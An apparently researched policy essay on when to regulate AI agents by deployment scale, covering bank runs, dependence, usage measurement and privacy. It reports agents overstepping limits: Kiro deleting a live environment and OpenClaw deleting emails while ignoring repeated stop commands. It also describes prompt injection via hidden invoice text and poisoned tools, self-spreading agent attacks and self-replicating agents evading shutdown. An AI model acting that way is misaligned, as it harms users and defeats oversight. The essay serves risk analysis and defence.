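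Bank runs are the most discussed example of correlated behaviour by agents. An agent that manages someone's savings could watch the news and move the money as soon as a bank looks weak. If millions of agents react to the same news in this way, the bank could run out of cash before anyone can reassure its depositors. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave this warning in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, in the same month, a Bank of England committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

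Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated bank runs. In each simulation, 15 agents with deposits in one bank decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank paid those who withdrew from its cash first, then had to sell assets at a discount, which made it weaker for everyone who stayed. The bank failed in 77% of the 35 baseline simulations, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble and it would have survived if they had stayed.

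The 77% isn't a forecast, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail, gave every agent in a simulation the same model, and didn't let them communicate. When the agents could form coalitions whose members committed to leaving their money in, the failure rate fell to 26%, so the result depends heavily on the rules of the market. People can also start a very fast run without agents. Fu and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, where depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023.

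According to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026), technical hurdles and depositors' inertia also make such runs less likely. An agent can't move savings if its owner never connected it to the account.

Floods of automated requests work in a similar way. Stein's example is agents with browser or telephone tools overwhelming government websites or emergency lines designed for people. The peak number of requests matters more than the total. If 100,000 agents each call a helpline once a year at random times, the helpline gets about 11 calls an hour. If they all call within an hour of the same news alert, it gets 100,000 in that hour, although the annual total is the same.

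Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical and says they have not yet materialised. Correlated behaviour can also be useful. When Ross and colleagues added agents to a simulated market, prices tracked the asset's true value more closely. But in a market made up entirely of agents, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline when every agent read the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued.

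A test of one agent would miss most of this, since each decision to withdraw can look sensible on its own. A regulator needs both tests with many agents and deployment indicators that show how much of a market agents control. Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated they are in particular markets or periods, and how closely their actions correlate.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't remove the risk from a shared model, so regulators should limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Their argument is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. For irreversible harm, the conclusion depends on the assumption that review can't stop the harmful action in time. That seems right for an instant cryptocurrency transfer but too pessimistic for a payment that a bank holds for 24 hours. They also accept that using a variety of models isn't enough, because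 agents that defer to one another more under stress can all act the same way at once even if they share no model.

### Slow changes such as dependence

A hypothetical company starts using agents to handle its supplier payments. In the first year, the staff who used to do this work can take over if the agents stop, and an outage takes up an afternoon of their time. By the fifth year, most of those people have left, and an outage stops payments for two weeks. Even if the agents fail no more often than before, the company's dependence on them has raised the harm per failure, which is the third term in the formula for expected harm.

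Human oversight can also erode gradually. If a reviewer can properly check 500 actions a day, checking 10 million a day takes 20,000 reviewers. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a human to check every agent action is unlikely to be realistic (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). Human approval that is an effective safeguard in a pilot project may therefore become a formality a few years later.

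There is little evidence on such effects. Stein mentions changes in the job market for entry-level software developers and the possibility that agents editing web pages will make online content less diverse. Fewer junior jobs could mean fewer people who can take over from agents later, but they don't show that companies have become dependent on agents. A capability evaluation can't measure dependence, and a count of agent actions measures it only indirectly. A company could learn more by switching its agents off for a day and recording how much of the work still gets done. Because dependence develops over years, a regular review probably suits it better than an emergency trigger.

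### Prompt injection and self-spreading attacks

Some attacks don't fit neatly into one group. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as white text on an invoice that tells the agent to pay a different account. A single attacker is enough, but Nagaraj and Lee show that wide use makes the attack more profitable if the possible gain grows with the number of agents and the cost of the attack doesn't.

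Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop, works on 1% of the agents that encounter it, and steals $200 each time it works. The attacker makes an average of $2 per exposed agent and breaks even at 25,000 agents. With a million exposed agents, the attack brings in $2 million. A deployment trigger set somewhat below 25,000 agents would make sense for this kind of attack. It would not protect a company treasurer whose agent can move $10 million, because that agent is worth attacking on its own.

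Permissions matter for both. As Stein explains, an agent is more likely to encounter hidden instructions if it reads the open web, and it can act on them only if it has suitable tools. Criminals have already manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agent that can read invoices but not make payments could still mislead its user, but the user would have a chance to notice.

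In a self-spreading attack, each compromised agent passes the malicious instructions to others. Whether the attack dies out depends on how many more agents each one compromises on average. If an agent contacts 20 others and 4% of those contacts succeed, the average is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent will reach about five in total. If 6% succeed, the average is 1.2, and the attack can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable agents.

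Nagaraj and Lee add a second route, in which a compromised agent persuades others in ordinary language. If that route adds 0.3 to the original 0.8, the total is 1.1, and the attack can spread even though neither route could sustain it alone. Doubling the number of agents does not change these figures if each agent still contacts 20 others, but doubling the contacts to 40 would raise the original 0.8 to 1.6. A trigger for this risk should therefore track connections between agents.

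Shared tools can also connect agents that never contact each other. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which someone compromises a popular online tool so that its replies contain hidden instructions. Some agents follow the instructions, others copy them into summaries for agents at other companies, and the attack reaches dozens of organisations within hours. They also cite confirmed incidents involving malicious instructions in the documentation for agent "skills", the add-ons that teach an agent a task.

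An agent that could copy itself and avoid shutdown could cause harm with only one user, however many copies it eventually made. By the time a deployment indicator showed the copies spreading, it might be too late to stop them, so the safeguard has to depend on testing whether the agent can replicate.

### Measuring exposure without counting users

Ranking agents by number of users can put the less risky one first. For example, a calendar assistant might have 20 million users, but its mistakes mostly cause missed meetings. A payment agent might have only 300 corporate customers but send 2 million payments a day, averaging $400 each. If 30% of those payments can't be recovered, mistaken payments could permanently lose up to $240 million a day.

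A better measure would start by counting only actions that change something outside the agent. Stein usefully separates tools for reading data and reasoning from tools for taking action. If every click counted, an agent that clicks 40 times to make one payment would seem to have 40 times the exposure of one that pays through a direct connection to the bank.

The measure would also include permissions, even those the agent rarely uses. Nagaraj and Lee compare them to unused credit lines, which banks count as partial exposure because borrowers tend to draw on them in a crisis. An agent that usually sends $400 but could send $10 million has a much larger exposure than its payment history suggests. Permissions are easy to describe for a tool that only transfers money but hard for a browser, which can do almost anything a person can do online. Data on tool downloads give a rough early picture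 of agents' permissions.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the action itself. For example, a 24-hour hold makes a payment reversible for a day, if someone checks it in that time.

The last component is concentration, the share of actions that depend on the same model, provider or tool. If one model makes all the payments in the example, a single fault could affect the full $240 million, compared with $48 million if five models each make a fifth of the payments and fail independently. Bank regulators likewise consider more than size when they decide which banks to supervise most closely.

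Combining these risks into one score would require converting between them, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert a leaked customer record into a sum of money or a broken rule. A regulator could instead set separate thresholds for, say, irreversible payments and access to medical records, but how to choose the numbers is still unsolved. Nagaraj and Lee leave open how to estimate their quantities from real usage data, and Stein asks what concentration of agent transfers would make a payment system vulnerable to cascading failure. Any threshold for concentration would have to be provisional until that question is answered.

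## How agent use is measured, and what privacy protection hides

A regulator can set a threshold for agents' payments or permissions only if someone counts them. The company that runs the model usually has the best records, but those records contain customers' contracts, passwords and medical questions. Some AI companies therefore have a model read the records and show staff only summaries of what large groups of users do. This protects users' privacy, but it also tends to hide the rare, dangerous uses that are most important for a trigger to catch.

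### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *Clio*. Suppose a customer writes, "I'm Maria Lopez of Lopez Plumbing. Pay Harlow Pipes the $4,200 we owe them, in three instalments."

Clio first has a model summarise each request without identifying details, perhaps as "The user wants to pay a supplier in instalments." It then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups them with an algorithm called k-means. K-means starts with a set of centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

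Next, Clio drops any group with too few accounts or too few conversations. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private information. Another model checks the descriptions and deletes any group whose description still contains private information. An analyst might then see the title "Arrange payments to suppliers" and the size of the group, but nothing about Maria Lopez.

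Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's privacy steps on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. A model did the rating, though it had scored 98% on a separate set of test cases. They also generated about 19,500 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. Accuracy fell to 84% for conversations on worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs. They attribute part of the drop to the models' evasiveness about such material, which also made the test data worse, but a safety trigger would rely on this kind of conversation. They estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so cost is less of a problem.

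Clio relies on several imperfect layers of protection and has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and in August 2026 presented a pilot in which outside researchers use it to study Claude's users. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit, whose testers couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

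### What a minimum size removes

Suppose the provider of a payment agent analyses a million conversations a week and drops any group with fewer than 50 accounts or 100 conversations (all numbers here are invented). The results include a group of 8,200 conversations about paying suppliers, from some 5,000 customers. Another 30 conversations, from 12 accounts, are about splitting up stolen money so that a bank's fraud checks miss it. If k-means puts those 30 conversations in their own group, the provider drops the group because it is too small.

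If k-means puts the laundering conversations with the supplier payments, they make up less than 0.4% of that group. A model that reads 50 summaries before writing the group's description has about an 83% chance of seeing none of them. Even if it sees one, it would probably leave the laundering out, because it is instructed to describe what the conversations have in common.

The provider could lower both minimums to ten, and the laundering group would appear if k-means had kept it separate. But so would a group of 11 employees at a small clinic who all asked about the same lawsuit. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

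How much this matters depends on the type of harm. A minimum of 50 accounts hardly affects a count of misdirected payments if a million customers use the agent. Clio is also good at finding some kinds of abuse that checking conversations one at a time would miss. In one case it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. But the minimum would hide the laundering group, which does serious harm with only 12 accounts.

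For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it then did one of these runs because it didn't expect to have foreseen every risk. The company can therefore look for rare uses, and a trigger could in principle be based on the unfiltered results, but outsiders would see only what the company chose to tell them.

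Two obstacles remain even inside the company. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's groups alone, because a suspicious group can include innocent users. A suspicious group should therefore probably trigger an investigation first. The second obstacle is that Anthropic excludes some accounts from the analysis, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. If a large bank had such a contract, its agents might make millions of payments that were never counted.

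### Agent actions without the rest of the session

Counting what agents do is harder than sorting conversations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where Anthropic can follow a whole session and measure, for example, how long the agent works before it stops. The other is the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent) from the API. Claude then rated each call for risk and autonomy, and judged whether a person was involved and whether the action could be undone.

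A person seemed to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions.

Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same session. If an accounting firm builds a payment agent on Claude, the agent might check a balance, add a payee, raise a transfer limit and send the money in four separate requests. Claude can read each request's context, so it may work out why the agent is raising the limit. But Anthropic can't tell that 300 such requests came from one agent that worked all night with nobody watching. A trigger based on hours without human involvement would therefore work for Claude Code but not for the thousands of agents that customers build.

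Tests also look like real use. The riskiest groups in the sample included calls that hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary-looking software. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, and it can't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place. Suppose a provider counts 500 attempted thefts a week, 480 of them tests. If the real thefts double from 20 to 40, the total rises by only 4%, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation. If the provider excluded everything that resembles a test, a criminal could avoid being counted just by describing the theft as a test.

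The estimate of human involvement can be too high or too low. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand where it could, and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. The estimate can also miss people, because a customer may have staff who review an agent's work after it leaves the API, and Anthropic wouldn't see them. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data to settle such cases.

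Anthropic reports average scores for groups of similar actions and leaves out groups with too few calls or customers. An average can hide a few high-risk actions. If 990 actions in a group score 1 for risk and ten score the maximum of 10, the group's average is 1.09.

Other companies' figures have much the same strengths and limits. OpenAI publishes data on ChatGPT use through a hub called Signals, with a separate series on businesses that covers work done by agents. It describes Signals as a standardised, regularly updated reference point that can support independent analysis. Anthropic followed its February study with one of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Regular publication helps to spot trends, but a regulator can learn how many payments went out without approval only if a company chose to measure that.

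Often no single company has a full record of what an agent did. When an agent makes a payment, for example, the model provider sees the request, the accounting firm knows whether anyone approved it, and the bank knows whether the money arrived. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point out that these parties don't share their records, and that storing every step an agent takes would be impractically expensive for a business such as a bank. They note that network security staff handled a similar volume of data by sampling it, for instance by recording one in every 1,000 packets of internet traffic.

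Sampling works well for common events but, like a minimum size, tends to miss rare ones. If agents take 20 dangerous actions in a week, a one-in-1,000 sample has only a 2% chance of including any of them. Srikumar and Nguyen also describe a better method for rare events. Anthropic runs a simple check on all traffic and reserves more compute-intensive analysis for the small share that looks risky, which cut the extra computing needed for one of its safety systems from 23% to about 1%. This method still misses dangerous actions that the first check doesn't flag.

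### Counting 177,436 public tools

Outsiders can't read these records, but they can see which tools developers publish for agents. Stein, of the UK's AI Security Institute, counted tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A developer publishes a small program called an MCP server, which gives an agent one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending a payment.

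Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the Smithery registry. After he removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars and pages that weren't servers, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on something outside the agent. Stein could also find monthly download figures for about a fifth of the servers.

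Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer.

To calculate these percentages, Stein assumed that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it, because he had download counts only for whole servers. If a server offers eight tools for editing files and two for reading them, each download adds eight editing actions to the total, even if the user's agent only reads files. A mistake about a few popular servers could also noticeably change the result, because the top 1% of servers accounted for 79% of downloads on NPM, one of the two download sites he used.

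The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, while the total number of public tools grew about 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments didn't take a larger share of the total. Publishing a server has also become much easier. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so some of the growth may reflect easier programming more than demand for agents that make payments.

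Stein checked the model's sorting by having people with advanced machine learning degrees label samples of 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the model judged | People agreed with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool reads, analyses or acts | 81% | 0.70 |
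| What kind of payments a server can make, if any | 83% | 0.42 |
| Which field of work a tool belongs to | 74% | 0.57 |
| Whether a server is general-purpose or narrow | 72% | 0.30 |

The rise of action tools is therefore better supported than the payment count, although the payment row has the highest raw agreement. If 90% of servers have nothing to do with payments, two people who each answered "no payments" 90% of the time without looking would agree 82% of the time by chance.

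Classification errors also distort a count more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 19,388 servers can make payments, and the model labels all of them correctly but also mislabels 3% of the rest as payment servers. The count would be about 1,550, and more than a third of those would be false. The number of false cases would grow with the total number of servers, even if nobody published another payment tool.

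### Early signals and legal thresholds

Each download is one installation, which may lead to no payments or to 10,000 a day. Download sites don't count copies that a company stores and reuses, or servers that agents reach over the internet without installing anything. But a company that sets up a fresh virtual computer for each job may download the same tool hundreds of times. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. He compared them with Smithery's counts of actual use and found that software and IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses.

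He nevertheless treats downloads as an early signal, and one example lends this some support. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its Claude app the following April, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. A regulator watching GitHub would have had four to eight months' notice. But such examples are easy to find in hindsight. Judging how good the signal is would also require counting the tools that looked just as promising but were never widely adopted.

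Using downloads as a legal threshold is much harder to defend. If a law imposed duties at a million downloads, a company could stay below the threshold with the same number of users by hosting its server online, so that nobody needed to download it. A competitor could push the company over the threshold by running a script that repeatedly downloads its server. Because any model can use an MCP server, a regulator also couldn't tell from the count which AI company's agents are making the payments, and so whom to regulate.

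The two positions are compatible in practice, because a regulator can act on weaker evidence when it is only requesting information. Stein suggests using tool data to decide where to conduct interviews and ask for usage data. For example, if downloads of payment servers doubled in three months, a financial regulator could ask the largest providers how many payments their agents make without approval. The answers could then trigger safeguards.

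Public tools may also become less informative about what agents do. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and an agent could use a browser-control tool to shop, file taxes or move money. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed. The method also misses private tools, including any that AI companies build for agents they run in-house.

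### Adding noise instead of dropping groups

A company can protect small groups without deleting them by slightly changing the numbers it publishes. Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Formally, take any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ only in one customer's data. A procedure *M* is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if for every set of possible results *S*:

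P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*)

Adding or removing one customer can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely when ε = 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

If the provider counts accounts that launder money, like the 12 in the earlier example, and adds the standard noise for ε = 1, the published number will be within three of the true one about 95% of the time. A regulator would usually see a number between 9 and 15, but would have seen nothing under a minimum size of 50. However, the provider has to decide in advance to count laundering, so this method doesn't help it discover a kind of misuse that nobody thought of.

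The method also can't reveal a lone criminal, because noise of this size easily hides the difference between zero accounts and one, as differential privacy is meant to do. A published statistic with this protection therefore can't serve as the trigger for responding to a harm that needs only one user.

A count of actions needs more noise than a count of accounts, because one customer can take many actions. If the provider counts at most 10,000 payments per customer per week, the noise has to be 10,000 times larger, and the count will be off by up to 30,000 payments in 95% of weeks. That error hardly matters for a trigger set at five million unapproved payments, where it is 0.6%, but it makes the figure useless for a trigger set at 300 suspicious transfers.

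Repeated publication adds to the problem because each new figure reveals a little more. Under the simplest accounting, a provider that wants ε = 1 for a whole year of weekly figures must add 52 times as much noise to each figure as it would if it published only one. The count of laundering accounts could then be off by about 156, which would again hide the 12 accounts.

OpenAI uses differential privacy for the totals it publishes in Signals. Written summaries are harder to protect this way, which is why Tamkin and colleagues didn't try it for Clio. *Urania* (2025) presents a method for protecting summaries with differential privacy, which describes groups of conversations using only keywords that several conversations share. Annamalai and colleagues think systems like Clio need a formal guarantee of this kind. Such a guarantee would protect users better, but the summaries would still leave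 out a word that appears in only one dangerous conversation.

### Who could check the figures

Noise protects users, but it doesn't show that the company counted honestly. The Next Web pointed out that no independent third party had verified OpenAI's usage figures for Codex, its programming agent. A privacy audit like Anthropic's doesn't verify usage figures either, since it tests only whether outsiders can identify users.

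If a trigger has real consequences, the company's usage reports would need an audit much like that of its financial accounts. An auditor could inspect the code that counts use and compare the totals with customers' bills. A company has little reason to leave paid use out of its billing records, so a large discrepancy would need explaining. Banks' records would provide another check on the reported use of payment agents.

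These comparisons would catch missing payments but not payments that the company had wrongly classified as harmless. Reading a random sample wouldn't help much, because sampling misses rare events. The auditor could instead plant some cases. Suppose it sends 200 staged laundering attempts through ordinary accounts, with the banks' cooperation, and the company's monitoring flags 150. If the company reported 30 real attempts that week, the true number is probably closer to 40, provided that real criminals are no better at hiding than the auditor.

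An auditor bound by confidentiality could also see data on small groups that the company shouldn't publish. It could tell the regulator that the count had passed the threshold without naming the accounts or describing what they did. The experts in the 2024 survey of AI thresholds preferred accredited third parties to AI companies for this sort of check. A financial regulator might check payments directly.

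The records would still be scattered across companies. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. An auditor could then match the provider's record of a payment to the accounting firm's approval and the bank's transfer. But matched records reveal much more about a customer than any one company's logs do, so Srikumar and Nguyen want the format to specify from the start what companies log, who may see it and how long they keep it.

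## Why use lags behind capability and sometimes runs ahead of it

Even accurate, audited usage figures would be a poor guide to what agents can do. Most people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, and some give them more than they should. A trigger based only on use or only on capability can therefore miss a change in the other.

### How long people let Claude Code work

The best evidence of unused ability comes from the study Anthropic published in February 2026. It covers Claude Code as well as the sample of API tool calls described earlier. In Claude Code, Anthropic can time each turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

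The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

This rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that models could already do more than people asked of them, and that users gradually came to trust the agent with harder work. But the product also improved daily, which could produce a smooth rise too. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled.

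After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February. Newcomers can lower a percentile even if nobody changes their habits. Suppose two in every 1,000 turns by experienced users last more than 45 minutes, and none by newcomers do. Once newcomers account for half of all turns, only one turn in 1,000 lasts that long, so the 99.9th percentile falls to 45 minutes. The number of long turns hasn't changed, so it is a better basis for a trigger than the percentile.

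Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from approving every step to watching and intervening. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before their 750th session.

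On Anthropic's API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

### Forty-two minutes and five hours

Anthropic compares its longest turns with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, roughly a seventh as long, but this does not necessarily mean that even the boldest users rely on only a seventh of the model's ability.

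But as Anthropic points out, METR's five hours is how long the work would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would do seven hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, which is more than METR's figure. A turn also ends whenever Claude asks a question, so one long task can be recorded as a dozen short turns. METR's tests involve no such conversation, and mistakes in them have no real consequences.

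METR's figure is also for a 50% success rate, and few companies would let an agent pay their suppliers on those odds. As a rough model, assume the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work that a task contains. For a task that takes a person *t* hours:

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/5)

Under this assumption, a user can hand over tasks of about 46 minutes if they need a 90% success rate, and about four minutes if they need 99%. METR fits a different curve, so the exact numbers would differ, but much of the apparent overhang would still disappear for anyone who needs high reliability. An overhang probably exists, at least in programming, but nobody can measure it by comparing 42 minutes with five hours.

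### Why companies hold agents back

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how much freedom they give their agents. They received 306 survey responses and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about agents in use or in a pilot. The percentages are approximate because many of those 86 respondents skipped questions and the sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks.

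Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. Research prototypes typically ran for more steps than agents in real use, which suggests that many developers deliberately restrict an agent's autonomy before deploying it.

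The main reason was reliability. When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, including reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. In five of the 20 interviews, the agent was hard to connect to older systems with their own security and compliance rules, and this limited what it could do or where the company could use it. Many teams first gave the agent to their own employees, who could catch errors before those errors did much harm.

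Checking an agent's output also takes work. Among the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to verify the output. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but one team using an AI agent for insurance learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. This difference may help explain why software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample.

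A small gain in reliability can cause a large jump in autonomy if it makes checking an agent's work cost more than it saves. Suppose a clerk processes an invoice in six minutes, at a cost of $3. An agent does the same work for 20 cents, but the clerk spends four minutes checking it, which costs $2, so the company saves 80 cents per invoice. Without the check it would save $2.80, minus the cost of any mistakes. If the check catches every mistake and a wrong payment costs $400, the company breaks even on dropping the check when the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong. It might therefore check every payment while the error rate is one in 150, then stop checking when a slightly better model brings the rate down to one in 250.

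The break-even point depends on who is liable for losses. If customers or banks absorb half of each loss, the company has reason to stop checking once errors fall to one in 100. At that rate, mistakes cost an average of $4 per payment in total, twice the cost of the check. If the company expects fines on top of its losses, it has reason to keep checking at lower error rates.

Pan and colleagues probably understate the effect of legal worries, because companies that avoided agents for legal reasons had no deployed agent to report. Broader surveys of AI use find such worries. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) summarises an OECD report that lists cost, integration and uncertainty about legal and data protection requirements among the obstacles to adoption. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited*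 (2026) covers a European Central Bank study in which firms that used AI little or not at all most often cited a lack of skills, followed by concerns about privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

### How many firms use AI

A US Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks found that 24.6% of businesses used AI in the period ending 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Larger firms use it more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over the latest six surveys. Many firms use AI in only part of their business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

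The wording of the question can change the result more than a year of real growth. Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the Bureau used to ask only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes in late 2025. When it broadened the question in November to cover any business function, the figure rose to about 18%. A trigger set at 15% would have fired even if no firm had changed its use of AI. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence", because of an executive order.

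Other surveys differ even more. The OECD estimates that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. In the European Central Bank's study, about 70% of euro-area firms reported some use, but only 7% called it significant. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. A count of firms does not show how much each user relies on AI. The executives in that survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, while Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the agent, according to Anthropic's later study.

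None of these surveys separates agents from other AI. OpenAI has published some figures on agents in the European Union, though only for its own customers. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe despite 8-fold surge* (2026), weekly use of OpenAI's agents by small and medium-sized firms grew more than eightfold between early May and 5 October 2026. OpenAI introduced an agent product called ChatGPT Work in July, and a convenient product can evidently close part of the lag within months. By September, agents produced over half of the text that OpenAI's models generated for business customers in the EU. As TechRadar's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'* points out, that figure measures the volume of output, not the share of firms that use agents.

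While use lags behind capability, a capability evaluation can find a dangerous ability that hardly anyone has used yet. A regulator needs deployment indicators to notice when use is catching up, such as the share of sessions with full auto-approval or the number of long runs without a human. The share of firms that use AI is not enough, because it could stay flat while existing customers switched off their checks.

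### When permissions exceed reliability

Some users give agents access that the agents aren't reliable enough to have. In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services was interrupted for 13 hours. According to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

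Amazon disputes that AI caused the interruption and blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It says that the incident affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

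The dispute over blame matters less for choosing a trigger, because both accounts describe overly broad permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. Amazon responded by limiting permissions, requiring peer review for access to live systems.

A capability threshold would not have helped, since deleting an environment takes no unusual skill. A count of users would not have helped either, because it doesn't distinguish a developer who asks for help with a comment from one who lets an agent rebuild a live system. Amazon was already tracking use closely. According to the Financial Times, it wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, though there is no evidence that this target contributed to the outage. Amazon could have seen the risk by counting the changes agents made to live systems without a second person's approval.

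In the second case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that this had worked well on a "toy inbox". Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent condenses its record of a session to make room for more. Her instruction to wait was lost, and the agent started clearing out old emails. Her screenshots show her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm while it carried on.

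The account comes mainly from Yue, and reports of the damage differ. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete them. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, as a precaution.

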